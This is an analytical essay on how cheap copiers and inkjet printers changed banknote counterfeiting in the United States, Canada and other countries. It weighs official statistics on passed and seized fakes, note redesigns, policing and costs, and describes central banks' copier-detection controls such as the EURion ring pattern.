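- GAO warned that the Secret Service might simply have become better at tracing notes to foreign presses. If agents mistook some foreign notes for American ones in 1993, domestic output was smaller than it seemed, which would strengthen the case for addition.
- Fiscal 2005 was an unusually bad year, with a total 29 per cent above that of 2004. Inkjet notes alone still came to $23.5 million in 2004.
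- Nobody knows what American presses would have produced if printers had never arrived. The currency had more than doubled in value since 1993. If domestic press work had grown at the same pace, printers could have displaced about $20 million of it, and only about a third of the digital notes would count as additional.

The Treasury's figures for inkjet notes show the change year by year. In the next table, the totals for years before 1999 are approximate because they come from dividing the value of inkjet notes by their share of all notes passed.

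| Fiscal year | All passed | Inkjet | Other methods | Counterfeiting operations closed | Of which inkjet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about $35 million | $0.2 million | about $35 million | 153 | 29 |
| 1996 | about $25 million | $0.8 million | about $25 million | 198 | 101 |
| 1997 | about $32 million | $6.1 million | about $26 million | 435 | 321 |
| 1998 | about $40 million | $17.1 million | about $23 million | 616 | 547 |
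| 2001 | $47.5 million | $18.4 million | $29.1 million | 651 | 608 |
| 2003 | $36.6 million | $15.7 million | $20.9 million | 477 | 456 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $29.2 million | $27.1 million | 611 | 598 |

Whether inkjet notes added to other fakes or replaced them depends on the years compared. Between 1996 and 2005, inkjet notes rose by about $28 million and other fakes also rose slightly, so inkjet notes added to the total. Between 1995 and 2003, inkjet notes rose by about $15 million and other fakes fell by about $14 million, so inkjet notes almost entirely replaced other fakes. The 1995 total is the least certain number in the table, since rounding alone means it could be anywhere from $32 million to $39 million. The years from 1996 to 1998 are the most informative, because inkjet counterfeiting took off then and other influences had little time to change. In that period, inkjet notes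 rose by about $16 million and other fakes fell by about $2 million.

The use of other counterfeiting methods also changed for reasons unrelated to digital printing. Colombian gangs, who used offset presses and drug-smuggling routes, made 41 per cent of the fakes passed in the United States in fiscal 2001, according to a 2003 Treasury report on the New York Fed's website. By 2005 their share was about 15 per cent, after police units that the United States had helped to train and fund closed dozens of Colombian plants. Counterfeiters in other countries filled part of the gap. One group of notes that the Secret Service traced to the Caucasus grew from $1.5 million in 2003 to $5.3 million in 2005. A fall in press-printed notes between two years may therefore be due more to Colombian police work than to the spread of inkjet printers.

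Digital notes kept their lead after 2005. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reported, citing the Secret Service, that inkjet or laser printers had made nearly 60 per cent, or roughly $53 million, of the $88.7 million in fakes recovered in the country in fiscal 2013. "Recovered" may include seizures, so the closest comparison for 2005 is the $38 million of digital notes that the Secret Service either seized or recorded as passed.

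### Who the police caught

Police closed 153 counterfeiting operations in 1995 and 611 in 2005. The number using inkjet printers rose from 29 to 598, while the number of other kinds fell from 124 to 13. Even if all 111 of the other operations that disappeared had switched to inkjet printers, more than 450 of the inkjet operations in 2005 would have been new. This is the clearest sign in the record that cheap equipment brought in new offenders. The counts also depend on police effort, however, and "operation" covers anything from a print shop to a bedroom with a scanner.

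Arrests rose more slowly, from 1,856 to 3,717, with a peak of 5,241 in 2001. Police made about twelve arrests for each operation they closed in 1995 and about six in 2005, which is consistent with individuals and small groups replacing gangs. By 2005 nine in ten arrests involved inkjet notes. The value of inkjet notes passed that year was about $8,700 per inkjet-related arrest. The average offender must have passed less, since police do not catch everyone.

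The 2006 committee described the typical hobbyist as a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who works alone and prints a few notes at a time at home or at work. Hobbyists usually spend the notes themselves or through friends, and they favour $20 bills. The Treasury estimated that the equipment for a reasonably deceptive fake cost less than $300. Treasury officials denied that juveniles were the main problem, saying that juveniles had been involved in only about one in five of the operations closed over the previous five years. Both accounts can be right if hobbyists are only some of the people who counterfeit with printers. The committee classed petty criminals, who may be any age and may continue for years, separately from hobbyists, but it did not say how the $29.2 million divided between the two groups.

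The early inkjet cases suggest that a few counterfeiters made most of the notes. Of the 115 cases involving $20 notes in 1992 and 1993, the 41 with only one or two notes accounted for 59 of the 1,524 notes. Eight cases of 32 notes or more accounted for 868 notes, or 57 per cent, including 432 from a single case. The National Research Council's 1993 committee considered quantities that large more typical of petty criminals. Most of the new offenders were casual counterfeiters, so counting offenders exaggerates how much harm the casual ones added.

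Judson and Porter found that more than 95 per cent of the fake notes of $20 or less passed in 2002 were low-quality, the kind people make on copiers and computer printers. For 2023, Judson puts the share at nearly 90 per cent. Such notes pass only when the person taking them hardly looks, and this is not always a mistake, because some retailers tell staff to accept a suspected fake rather than risk a confrontation. The value of passed fakes of $20 or less doubled from $7 million in 2002 to about $14 million in 2023, a rise of about 18 per cent after inflation. Most of the money lost, about $76 million in 2023, was in fake $100s, and in 2002 nearly three quarters of those were high-quality notes. Casual counterfeiters of $20 bills are therefore the usual offenders in the arrest figures but cause a much smaller part of the loss.

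### How the forecasts turned out

The 1993 committee noted that copier and printer counterfeits had been doubling every year, but it did not predict that this would continue until 2005. If the doubling had continued, the total would have grown from $7 million in 1992, the middle of the committee's range, to about $57 billion in 2005, more than 7 per cent of all the US currency in the world. The actual figure for 2005 was less than a thousandth of that, at $31.3 million passed, or $38 million including domestic seizures. This represents growth of 12 to 14 per cent a year from 1992.

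The value of inkjet counterfeits passed rose almost a hundredfold between 1995 and 1998, from $175,000 to $17.1 million. Over the next seven years it rose by 71 per cent, about 8 per cent a year, while home printers kept getting better and cheaper. Evidently something other than the price of equipment had become the limit. It could have been the number of people willing to commit the crime, the attention of shop staff or the fear of arrest, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

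The committee predicted that casual counterfeiters would become the main threat. It was largely right about the number of operations, since by 1998 police were closing about eight inkjet operations for every one of any other kind. It was less accurate about the value of the notes, since foreign presses still supplied 40 per cent of the value passed in 2005 and the busier inkjet counterfeiters probably supplied much of the rest.

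The committee was too pessimistic about detection. It expected casual counterfeiters to be virtually impossible to track, yet police made 3,345 inkjet-related arrests in fiscal 2005. *Counterfeit Deterrence*, a US government fact sheet from 2006, gives a conviction rate of about 97.4 per cent for counterfeiting prosecutions. That rate covers only people who were charged, so it does not show that most offenders face charges, but it does suggest that counterfeiting leaves evidence.

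### Faults in the records

The claim that digital equipment made less than 1 per cent of counterfeits in 1995 and more than half in 2005 is the most quoted statistic in this history and one of the least reliable. The Treasury, the 2006 committee and the fact sheet all repeat it, and Nextgov sets the same starting figure against nearly 60 per cent in fiscal 2013. But the 1993 committee had reported $6 million to $8 million in copier-made fakes for 1992, when the total passed each year was about $20 million. Even if police seized most of those copies, copier counterfeiting would have had to almost vanish within three years for the 1995 figure to be right. Quercioli and Smith put the digital share of fake $20s passed in 1995 at 14 per cent, which also conflicts with that figure unless $20 notes made up less than about 7 per cent of the value passed.

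The most likely explanation is that the Treasury defined "digital" narrowly. Its "digital" value for 2005 is $29,154,000, which matches the inkjet row in the 2006 committee's table and leaves out the $2.2 million from copiers and laser printers. If the 1995 figure also counted only inkjet notes, "less than 1 per cent" is correct for inkjets but much too low for all digital counterfeits. In that case, the well-known rise makes the arrival of cheap copying look more sudden than it was, because office copiers had begun the change several years earlier.

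The 2006 committee also confused its seizure figures. In its text it contrasted about $100 million seized in 2004 with less than $15 million passed each year, and took the gap as proof that the Secret Service was very effective against stockpiles. Its own table for 2005 shows almost the reverse, with $56.2 million passed and $14.7 million seized in the United States. The Treasury's figures for 2004 are $43.9 million seized and $44.7 million passed worldwide. The committee's total for foreign seizures in 2005, $20.3 million, is also far below the Treasury's $37.9 million. These discrepancies weaken what the committee wrote about policing but do not affect the passed total, on which the two sources agree.

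GAO found several faults in the Secret Service's data. The records include only reported fakes, and they partly reflect where agents were looking. In fiscal 1994, almost half the detections abroad came from the six countries where the agency had permanent offices. Very good fakes are likely to be missing. A change in procedure can also look like a rise in counterfeiting. The Secret Service reported a 300 per cent rise in detections abroad in fiscal 1993, when its agents began to collect foreign data more actively. Large seizures distort the totals too. Several of them raised detections abroad from $14 million in 1988 to $88 million in 1989.

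Most of these faults concern foreign detections and seizures. GAO judged reporting inside the United States more consistent, so the domestic total of passed notes is the best series available. Adding seizures would reverse the trend. In 1991 the Secret Service seized $87 million on top of the $17.1 million passed, a total of about $104 million, though some of those seizures may have taken place abroad. In 2005 the domestic total of passed and seized notes was $71 million. That is a fall of about a third, over a period when the public's losses more than tripled. Seizures can fall while losses rise if there are fewer stockpiles for police to raid.

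### New banknote designs as a rival explanation

Redesigned notes may explain the falling rate of detection. Before the redesigns, the security features of US notes had barely changed since 1929, apart from a security thread and tiny lettering added in 1990. In March 1996 the Federal Reserve issued a $100 note with a watermark, colour-shifting ink and a larger portrait, and redesigned notes of lower value followed. A second round added background colours to the $20 note in October 2003, the $50 in 2004 and the $10 in 2006.

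The strongest evidence for the redesign comes from Federal Reserve detections split by the design that the counterfeiter had copied, which appear in the New York Fed's copy of the 2003 report. In 2002 there were 23.2 fakes for every million $100 notes of the 1996 design, and 183.3 for every million older ones. That eightfold gap overstates the new design's advantage, because the Federal Reserve withdrew genuine old notes as they came in. The value of the genuine old notes it processed fell from $88.9 billion in 1996 to $7.7 billion in 2002. The value of old-design fakes fell more slowly, by nearly 80 per cent, so their rate rose from 76.6 to 183.3 per million.

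It is fairer to compare each design when it was the more common one. The old design had 76.6 fakes per million in 1996. The new design had 0.8 that year, peaked at 34.8 in 2001, and then fell to 23.2. Counterfeiters had learned to copy the new note within five years, and by 2002 it accounted for nearly three quarters of the fake $100s that the Federal Reserve found. But even at its peak, its rate was less than half the old design's 1996 rate. The combined rate fell from about 60 per million in 1996 to 31 in 2002, partly because the volume of genuine notes grew. The value of the fakes fell by 27 per cent, while the value of notes processed grew by 44 per cent.

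Judson attributes the long decline at least partly to more secure notes and to teaching the public what to look for, but adds that no one can know exactly how much each factor contributed. The timing fits this explanation, since the rate at which the Federal Reserve found counterfeits fell fastest between 2000 and about 2010, as new designs replaced old ones. Most of the fall came before the $100 note was redesigned again in 2013.

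But this evidence mostly concerns skilled counterfeiters. According to the 2006 committee, hobbyists' notes rarely pass more than once and generally do not reach a Federal Reserve Bank, so a fall in the Banks' detections is weak evidence about them. In the Secret Service's records, inkjet notes increased about twentyfold in the two years after the 1996 redesign. It is unknown whether they would have increased even more without it. New features might not stop a casual counterfeiter. A watermark, for example, protects a shopkeeper only if the shopkeeper holds the note up to the light, and according to the government fact sheet, many counterfeiters do not try to reproduce the features and hope that nobody will check.

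The 2003 redesign did not visibly reduce the total at first. The value of passed fakes rose from $36.6 million in fiscal 2003, which ended nine days before the new $20 note appeared, to $56.2 million in fiscal 2005. This is weak evidence against the new notes, because fake $100s made up $40.6 million of the 2005 total and the $100 was not yet part of the new series. Counterfeiters could also keep copying the old $20s, which remained legal tender.

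## Canada's counterfeiting surge and the comparison with other currencies

Canada allows a comparison that American totals do not, because its notes were hard to copy when colour copiers arrived, easy to copy when home printers arrived, and hard to copy again after 2004. Canadians could buy the same equipment as Americans throughout. Sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.

### How cheap printing beat the old notes

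In the 1970s and 1980s, Canada was a centre for counterfeiting American money. According to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a review by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the copiers of the time could reproduce single-coloured American notes much more easily than multicoloured Canadian ones. The Bank of Canada expected copiers to improve, so in 1986 it began issuing its "Birds of Canada" notes with a foil patch that changed colour when tilted. A copier records the patch from only one angle, so the colour on a copy does not change. The RCMP judged that the patch worked for about a decade, until counterfeiters learned to imitate it.

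Canadians accepted 21,200 fake notes in 1992, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*, prepared in 2007 for court cases. The Bank's figures for the growth in genuine notes imply a rate of about 23 fakes per million genuine notes. Chant's figures imply that about 54,000 fakes were passed in 1993 and 129,000 in 2001. By 2000, copiers and inkjet printers had produced 98 per cent of the fakes that police and banks detected.

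The best-known case of this period came from Windsor, Ontario, where Wesley Weber made fake $100 notes of the Birds series. They first appeared in Toronto in June 2000, spread across Ontario and Quebec, and reached Detroit and London. By September 2007 almost $7.68 million worth had entered circulation. In 2001 fake $100s made up more than three quarters of the value of all fakes Canadians accepted. One capable counterfeiter could therefore account for much of that year's loss, but not for the later increase in counterfeiting. By 2004 the number of fake $100s had fallen by more than a quarter, while the total number of fakes had more than quadrupled, mostly because of fake $20s.

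The Bank of Canada had made matters worse in 2001, when it replaced its $5 and $10 notes with the first of the "Canadian Journey" series. The RCMP noted that the new notes had very few security features and quickly became popular with counterfeiters. In 2005 Canadians accepted almost as many fake $10s as fake $20s, although passing a fake $10 brings in half as much money for the same risk. From 2004 the Bank issued a more secure version with a holographic metallic stripe, a watermark portrait, a colour-shifting thread and a number that looks complete only when the note is held up to the light.

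| Year | Fakes passed | Rate (ppm) | Notes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21,200 | about 23 | Foil patch still hard to imitate |
| 2001 | about 129,000 | about 130 | Foil patch imitated, weak $5 and $10 issued |
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 | First striped notes issued |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 | Most notes in active use striped |
| 2010 | about 53,500 | 35 | Last full year before polymer |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 | Polymer notes alongside older paper ones |
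| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 | Mostly polymer |
| 2025 | 42,204 | about 16 | Mostly polymer |

Almost all the digital notes behind Canada's rise in counterfeiting from 1992 to 2004 were additional fakes, not replacements for notes printed on presses. Inkjet printers made between 75 and 89 per cent of Canadian fakes in each year from 2002 to 2006, copiers or laser printers made nearly all the rest, and presses made about 1 per cent. Even if presses had produced every fake that Canadians accepted in 1992, digital notes could have replaced only about 21,000 of them, and more than half a million digital notes were passed in 2004. If cheaper tools added little harm, the counterfeiting rate would have stayed roughly level, but Canada's rose twentyfold.

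The RCMP described the typical counterfeiter of 2007 as a local person skilled with computers who relied on a loose network of associates, often drug users, to spend the notes. American forecasters had instead feared office workers. One Vancouver offender made notes at home by feeding them through an inkjet printer several times, and had addicts pass them across British Columbia. An earlier investigation in the same province linked more than 115 people to about $2.3 million in fakes, roughly a fifth of the national value in 2004. Such people already had ways to distribute fakes and lacked only the skill to print them, so a scanner and printer helped them a great deal. This weakens the claim that determined offenders gain little from cheaper tools.

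The tools also let counterfeiters benefit from someone else's skill. Police in Peel, near Toronto, found images of notes on a seized computer that resembled images from a separate Toronto investigation. The RCMP inferred that criminals had begun trading the image files. Criminals could also pass on an engraver's plate, but they can copy a file any number of times without wearing it out.

### Conflicting figures for the peak and the fall

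The RCMP review puts the number of counterfeit notes passed in 2004 at over 648,000. According to the RCMP's *Currency Counterfeiting Statistics*, that figure combines about 553,000 passed notes with about 95,000 seized ones. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* gives 552,700 passed, worth $12.9 million. The review's value of $13 million therefore covers only the passed notes.

Canada's official counterfeiting rate of 470 ppm is almost certainly right, although an American report from 2006 put it at 1,000 ppm. The official rates for 2004, 2005 and 2006 imply about 1.18 billion, 1.23 billion and 1.30 billion genuine notes, which is plausible growth. A rate of 1,000 ppm would have required nearly 1.2 million fakes in 2004, almost twice as many as police recorded, even with seizures included.

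The Bank reported $6.7 million in passed fakes for 2006, while the RCMP review gave just over $4 million. The RCMP's tables support the Bank's figure, listing 287,088 notes worth $6.66 million. They also list about $4.2 million passed and seized in 2007, and elsewhere the review gives $4 million as the figure for 2007. The review's lower figure for 2006 therefore probably belongs to 2007. The error makes the fall between 2004 and 2006 look like two thirds, when it was about half.

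### What brought the number down

The RCMP credited the decline to the striped notes, dedicated enforcement teams, better awareness among shopkeepers and the public, and a boom in payment-card fraud that drew criminals away. The Bank mainly credited the new notes and police success against several large operations, and added that courts had become less lenient.

The RCMP set up the dedicated teams in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver in 2006, too late to have started the fall, because passed fakes had already dropped by 27 per cent in 2005. Ordinary investigations may have mattered more. In June 2006 police broke up a Toronto group that they said had made more than $9 million in fakes. That is about a quarter of the value of all fakes passed or seized from 2004 to 2006, although police may not have recovered all of the group's notes. In Winnipeg, the supply of fakes dried up after one ringleader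 was arrested in 2005. When so few groups make so much of the total, arrests can reduce it quickly, whatever the design of the notes.

The figures for each denomination allow a rough test because the Bank did not strengthen every note at once. It began issuing striped notes in 2004 but did not improve the $5 until November 2006.

| Fakes passed | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 13,932 | 13,202 | 16,813 | 16,382 |
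| $10 | 123,400 | 164,982 | 64,301 | 13,791 |
| $20 | 360,160 | 166,103 | 171,690 | 94,145 |
| $50 | 22,052 | 28,940 | 18,749 | 10,263 |
| $100 | 33,424 | 29,068 | 15,527 | 7,003 |

From 2004 to 2006, fakes of the $10 to $100 notes fell by half, while fakes of the $5 rose by a fifth. Tougher courts and the appeal of card fraud applied to every denomination, so neither explains the difference by itself. But this comparison is a weak test, because police had mainly pursued groups that printed larger notes, and those arrests could have produced the same pattern. Fake $5s also fell by less than 3 per cent in 2007, the first full year of the improved $5, perhaps because counterfeiters could keep copying the old one.

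Card fraud is the hardest explanation to check. The RCMP put it at almost $400 million a year by 2007 and thought it reasonable to conclude that its growth had caused the decline in counterfeiting, because organised groups preferred a crime with larger takings and less risk. Police in Edmonton reported criminals moving to card fraud while counterfeiting there halved. But the value of passed counterfeits fell by less than $10 million between 2004 and 2007, under 3 per cent of the card losses. Even if all of that money had moved to card fraud, the change would have been too small to see in the card figures.

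The RCMP found that hobbyists were turning to card fraud because the new notes had put them off counterfeiting, so this explanation overlaps with the others. The force predicted that chip-and-PIN cards, due for trial in late 2007, might send criminals back to counterfeiting. Counterfeiting did surge in 2008, but only of the striped $100 note, and by 2010 the total was lower than in any year since the early 1990s. Counterfeiting has never returned to its 2004 level, so the move to card fraud probably does not explain most of the fall.

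To the extent that offenders did move, or switched to other currencies, the fall in fake Canadian notes overstates the fall in harm. In 2007 the RCMP thought less sophisticated counterfeiters might be copying American notes because they could not reproduce the striped Canadian ones, but it warned that it was too early to tell.

The RCMP claimed that better notes and policing had almost completely eliminated hobbyists, but the same review contains evidence against this. Winnipeg police said that small groups and individuals, mostly amateurs without special skills, were becoming a larger problem, and in Quebec people acting alone did most of the production. There is better support for the narrower claim that hobbyists stopped copying the striped notes well. The RCMP found that their attempts were often quite poor and that many kept to the older designs.

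Professional counterfeiters quickly learned to copy the striped notes. The Toronto group was already producing fakes in four denominations when police caught it in 2006. In 2008, more than 63,700 fake striped $100s entered circulation, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025). In 2007, Canadians had accepted only about 7,000 fake $100s of all kinds.

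### Polymer notes and the rise in 2025

Canada's counterfeiting rate fell from 470 ppm in 2004 to 35 ppm in 2010, before the Bank of Canada began replacing paper notes with polymer, a thin plastic, in 2011. The 2010 figure comes from the Bank's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). More than nine tenths of the fall therefore came before the first polymer note, although polymer often gets credit for ending the problem.

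Polymer probably still helped. Passed fakes rose to 62,418 in 2014, of which 44,389 were $20s, and then dropped to 16,445 in 2015. In 2016, according to Bank of Canada figures, about two thirds of fake $20s still copied the striped paper note. By 2019 about five in every six fakes of all denominations copied polymer notes, but the rate was only 15 ppm. Counterfeiters had learned to imitate the new series to some standard, but the volume of fakes remained far below its 2004 level.

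The number of counterfeit notes passed in Canada then rose 88 per cent, from 22,478 in 2024 to 42,204 in 2025, and seizures more than tripled to 154,622. These are the final figures in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. Press reports give a lower seizure figure, 143,004, from a provisional RCMP table of February 2026. The rate is still low, at about 16 counterfeits passed per million notes in circulation, below the Bank of Canada's target of 30. The value passed, $2.5 million, is a fifth of the 2004 figure. An RCMP spokesperson said in April 2026 that the increase appeared to be continuing, according to *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026) in CCentral, a trade publication for convenience stores.

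Counterfeiting methods have changed since the first surge. Offset presses made almost no Canadian fakes in 2014 and 2015, but they made about 62 per cent of those passed or seized in 2025. The number of inkjet fakes also grew, from 9,591 in 2024 to 67,678 in 2025. The police do not count passed and seized notes separately, so a few large raids may have skewed these figures. Some of the supply now comes from abroad. The Government of Canada's *CBSA and RCMP seize over 100K in counterfeit Canadian currency* (2025) describes a search of a house in Nova Scotia, where officers found holographic stickers and about $70,000 in fakes. The goods had come from China. An offender who can order finished notes or holograms needs less skill than one who copies notes with a scanner.

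### What the defence cost

In the worst year, the fake notes passed had a total face value of $12.9 million, or about 40 cents for each Canadian. The cost of responding was several times higher.

After news of the Weber counterfeiting case broke, 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor and Montreal put up signs refusing large notes, and others across the country followed. Chant calculated that in 2001 there were fewer than three detected fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes. A shop that took $100 notes at random would therefore have lost about three cents on each, although the risk was much greater where Weber's notes were concentrated. About 5 per cent of retailers were still refusing at least one denomination around 2007. In response to the 2008 surge, 7 per cent of businesses in Toronto and 8 per cent in Montreal put up new signs. Counts of counterfeits don't include the harm to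 customers whose genuine notes were refused.

Small shops had some reason for their caution. The Bank calculates that a food retailer with a 5 per cent profit margin must sell about $2,000 of goods to recover the loss from a single fake $100 note. The Bank does not reimburse victims because it believes this would encourage counterfeiting.

The Bank's own costs were larger:

- It spent close to $29.2 million between 1997 and 2006 on developing and issuing the Canadian Journey notes. Canadians' total loss from passed fakes from 2004 to 2006 was about the same.
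- The new notes cost 9 cents each to make, compared with 6.5 cents before. With about 1.3 billion notes in circulation, that came to an extra $32 million or so each time the Bank replaced the whole stock.
- Its yearly spending on all currency work rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006. The increase of $57 million was more than four times the public's loss in the worst year.

Counterfeiting did not cause all of that increase. The Bank would have replaced worn notes and met growing demand anyway, and it attributes only part of its spending to security. Even if counterfeiting caused just a quarter of the increase, the yearly cost would have exceeded the $12.9 million the public lost in 2004.

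The polymer notes cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for the paper notes they replaced, but they last about four times as long, so printing them costs less per year of use. Developing them cost close to $20 million. Banks, shops, and vending and gaming companies then spent an estimated $100 million adjusting machines to handle them, nearly eight times the public's loss in 2004. Any new series would have required some of that spending. The Bank of Canada has since spent about $6 million developing a vertical $10 note, and its *Annual Report 2025* announces a vertical $20 with enhanced security features for early 2027. Some of these costs keep recurring because counterfeiters eventually catch up with each improvement.

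Canada's counterfeiting losses of $1.2 million in 2024 understate the harm done by cheap printers. The same printers had helped cause losses ten times as large when the notes were easier to counterfeit, and Canadians paid well over $100 million to make the notes hard to counterfeit again. Part of that money should be counted in the marginal risk of the tools.

### The same printers in other countries

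Counterfeit notes passed as real cost Americans about US$102 million in 2023 and Canadians about C$1.1 million. The next table adjusts for population and each year's exchange rate, but not for inflation.

| Loss per resident, in US cents | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All passed fakes, early 1990s | 2 (1992) | 7 (1991) |
| All passed fakes, 2004 | 31 | 15 |
| All passed fakes, 2023 | 2 | 30 |
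| Fakes of $20 or less, early 2000s | 20 (2004) | 2 (2002) |
| Fakes of $20 or less, 2023 | 0.1 | 4 |

Canadians' losses from counterfeiting started at less than a third of the American level, rose to twice that level, and ended at less than a tenth of it. Falling printer prices affected both countries, so they cannot explain why the two moved in opposite directions, but the countries also changed their defences at different times. The United States began issuing redesigned notes in 1996, just as inkjet counterfeiting started, whereas Canada issued its weakest notes in 2001, when good printers were already common. Canada later moved to polymer, while the United States kept paper and continued to accept every old design.

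The rows for small notes give the better test of casual counterfeiting, because foreign presses made many of the large American fakes. In the early 2000s, losses per person from small fakes were about eight times as high in Canada as in the United States. By 2023 they were about thirty times as high in the United States. Differences in policing and in the use of cash must account for some of this change, but it seems unlikely that either could produce so large a reversal without differences in the notes themselves.

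Australia had the most secure notes when home printers arrived, since it has printed all its notes on polymer since 1996. Its counterfeiting rate in the early 2000s was 5 to 10 ppm, according to Inside Retail's report of a central bank study, while Canada's was climbing to 470. Most counterfeiters could not print on plastic at first, and polymer kept counterfeiting low for well over a decade. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) records that detections began to rise steadily around 2010 and reached 27 ppm in 2015, by which time most fakes were on polymer. As printing became cheaper, even poor fakes began to appear on plastic.

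The Australian rate fell to 9 ppm in 2021. The Reserve Bank attributes most of the fall up to 2019 to police closing several large operations, and it used regression analysis to separate the effect of its second polymer series from other factors. For the $50 and $100 notes, each ten-percentage-point increase in the new series' share of notes reduced detections by about 70 a month, or roughly 5 per cent of the recent level. If that relationship held throughout, replacing every old note would cut detections by about half. The bank found no effect for lower denominations. It also found that COVID-19 lockdowns reduced detections by about 7 per cent, because people had fewer chances to spend fakes in shops.

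British figures show that counterfeiting can fall sharply without a new note. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* record 249,000 fake £10 notes in 2013 and 23,000 in 2016, a drop of 91 per cent, although the Bank did not issue a polymer £10 until September 2017. If it had issued the note in 2013, polymer would have appeared to cause the drop. Fake £10s fell again after the polymer note arrived, from 43,000 in 2017 to 8,000 in 2018, while fake £20s, which were still paper, rose from 403,000 to 434,000. That comparison does suggest that polymer helped. When the £20 changed to polymer in 2020, fake £20s fell by 61 per cent in a year, but the pandemic had closed many shops at the same time. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* attributes the decline since 2019 to polymer, the withdrawal of paper notes, police action and electronic payments, but does not estimate how much each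 contributed.

Central banks also tend to introduce new notes when counterfeiting is at its worst. A peak caused by one or two busy gangs would probably have passed anyway, so we should expect some improvement after a redesign even if the redesign does nothing. The timing of the Canadian rise is therefore better evidence of the effect of note design than the timing of the fall. The foil patch failed and the weak 2001 notes appeared before counterfeiting peaked, and home printers were already spreading in countries where the rate stayed low. Weak notes and cheap printers together caused Canada's surge, and Australia's experience shows that the printers alone were not enough. We can't tell from the records how much of Canada's recovery came from the striped notes and how much from arrests.

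Comparing different currencies' counterfeiting rates in a single year is less reliable than comparing changes over time. In 2025 the euro area had 14 detected fakes per million genuine notes (ppm), according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The rate was about 41 ppm in Britain and 16 ppm in Canada. The Reserve Bank of Australia warns that monitoring and reporting differ between countries, and hoarding lowers the rate for some currencies more than for others. A gap of two or three ppm therefore means little, but Canada's rate of 470 ppm in 2004 was too far above those of most other currencies for such differences to explain. In a Bank of Canada chart for 2004 to 2006, very few of the twelve other currencies, which included the yen, the euro and the pound, came close to Canada's rate.

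The euro area has also gained casual offenders who buy fake notes instead of printing them. RAND's *Movie Money in the EU* (2024) describes notes that resemble real ones but carry small disclaimers, supposedly for use in films. Sellers offer them openly on large shopping websites, and they have attracted young people with no criminal record. RAND inferred from border seizures that most come from outside the EU, notably China. These crude notes became more common while good-quality fakes declined, which looks more like substitution than Canada's experience did. The euro's counterfeiting rate rose for several years after 2021 and reached 18 ppm in 2024, as Mitchell notes in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*, but it then fell to one of its lowest levels since the currency began.

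The RCMP spokesperson linked Canada's rise in 2025 to better printing technology and said that several other countries had reported increases. British detections doubled that year, from 99,000 to 200,000. But euro detections fell by 20 per cent, although European counterfeiters could buy the same printers.

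## Controls built into copiers, printers and software: how they work and what is known of their effect

A new banknote design makes a fake harder to pass. Central banks also tried to stop people making fakes by asking manufacturers to build controls into their devices and software. These controls refuse, degrade or mark forbidden output, and three came into use between about 1993 and 2004. Colour copiers stop when they detect a pattern of small rings on the original. Imaging software, scanners and inkjet printers stop when they detect a digital watermark, a faint signal that the issuer hides in the note's artwork. Colour laser printers and copiers add a code of tiny yellow dots to each page, which can lead police to the machine.

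If these controls prevented a lot of counterfeiting, the low rates in many countries are poor evidence that cheaper tools add little harm when they lack such controls.

### How central banks and copier makers reached an agreement

In January 1993 the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, formed Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) to reduce counterfeiting with colour copiers and computers. Armand (1995), who chaired its steering committee, described its progress in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve. At the Bank of Japan's suggestion, the group had approached the Japan Business Machine Makers Association, whose members then made every colour copier in the world. The Japanese company Omron had developed a "common mark" for the association. Banks could print the mark on their notes, and copiers could recognise it. Armand expected new copiers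 to include a detector for the mark from August 1996.

The group also wanted a second system, in which copiers would use microwaves to detect special fibres in the paper. Armand argued that counterfeiters would struggle to defeat two very different technologies by trial and error. The manufacturers had never used microwaves in copiers and feared compatibility problems, and a second detector would have made copiers more expensive. Three years later the system's developers had switched to radio waves and were still trying to persuade the association, according to draft minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998), which provided the group's secretariat, sent to members. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the manufacturers could accept the cheaper control and delay the other.

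When the banks made these plans, the threat was still mostly a forecast. At a meeting of American officials in July 1995, the Secret Service reported that $23 million in fakes had been passed in the United States that fiscal year and that 88 per cent of them had come from abroad, mainly from Colombia. Ferguson (1995) circulated the minutes, *ACD Steering Committee Meeting*, which also record that the United States and Japan planned to use Omron's system with marks reserved for them. This plan worried other members of the study group.

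### The ring pattern that copiers recognise

The mark remained unexplained until February 2002, when *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) described it on a single slide. Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had noticed that many recent banknotes carried the same arrangement of five circles, each about a millimetre across. The circles are usually yellow and sometimes green or orange. The name combines EUR, the euro's currency code, with Orion.

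Pale yellow rings are hard for people to notice on white paper but easy for a scanner to detect, because yellow ink absorbs blue light and so appears dark in the blue part of the scanned image. The copier searches that part of the image for small circles and checks whether their positions match the pattern. Designers can hide the rings in decoration. Murdoch (2004) observed in *Software Detection of Currency* that the rings on the American $20 note issued in 2003 are the zeros of small yellow "20"s in the background.

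A copier that works this way detects the mark rather than the banknote itself, so it needs no library of the world's banknotes. In 2004 richard, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make one copier indicate that it had found currency. When another central bank adopts the mark, older copiers will already recognise its new notes.

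Armand acknowledged that a bank has to redesign a note before it can carry the mark, and warned that people might find a way round the system if they learned what the mark was for.

### The digital watermark and the Counterfeit Deterrence System

In 1995 the study group already regarded scanners linked to personal computers as a greater potential threat than copiers. A control for them took much longer, because copying was now split between a scanner, a program and a printer, often from three different companies.

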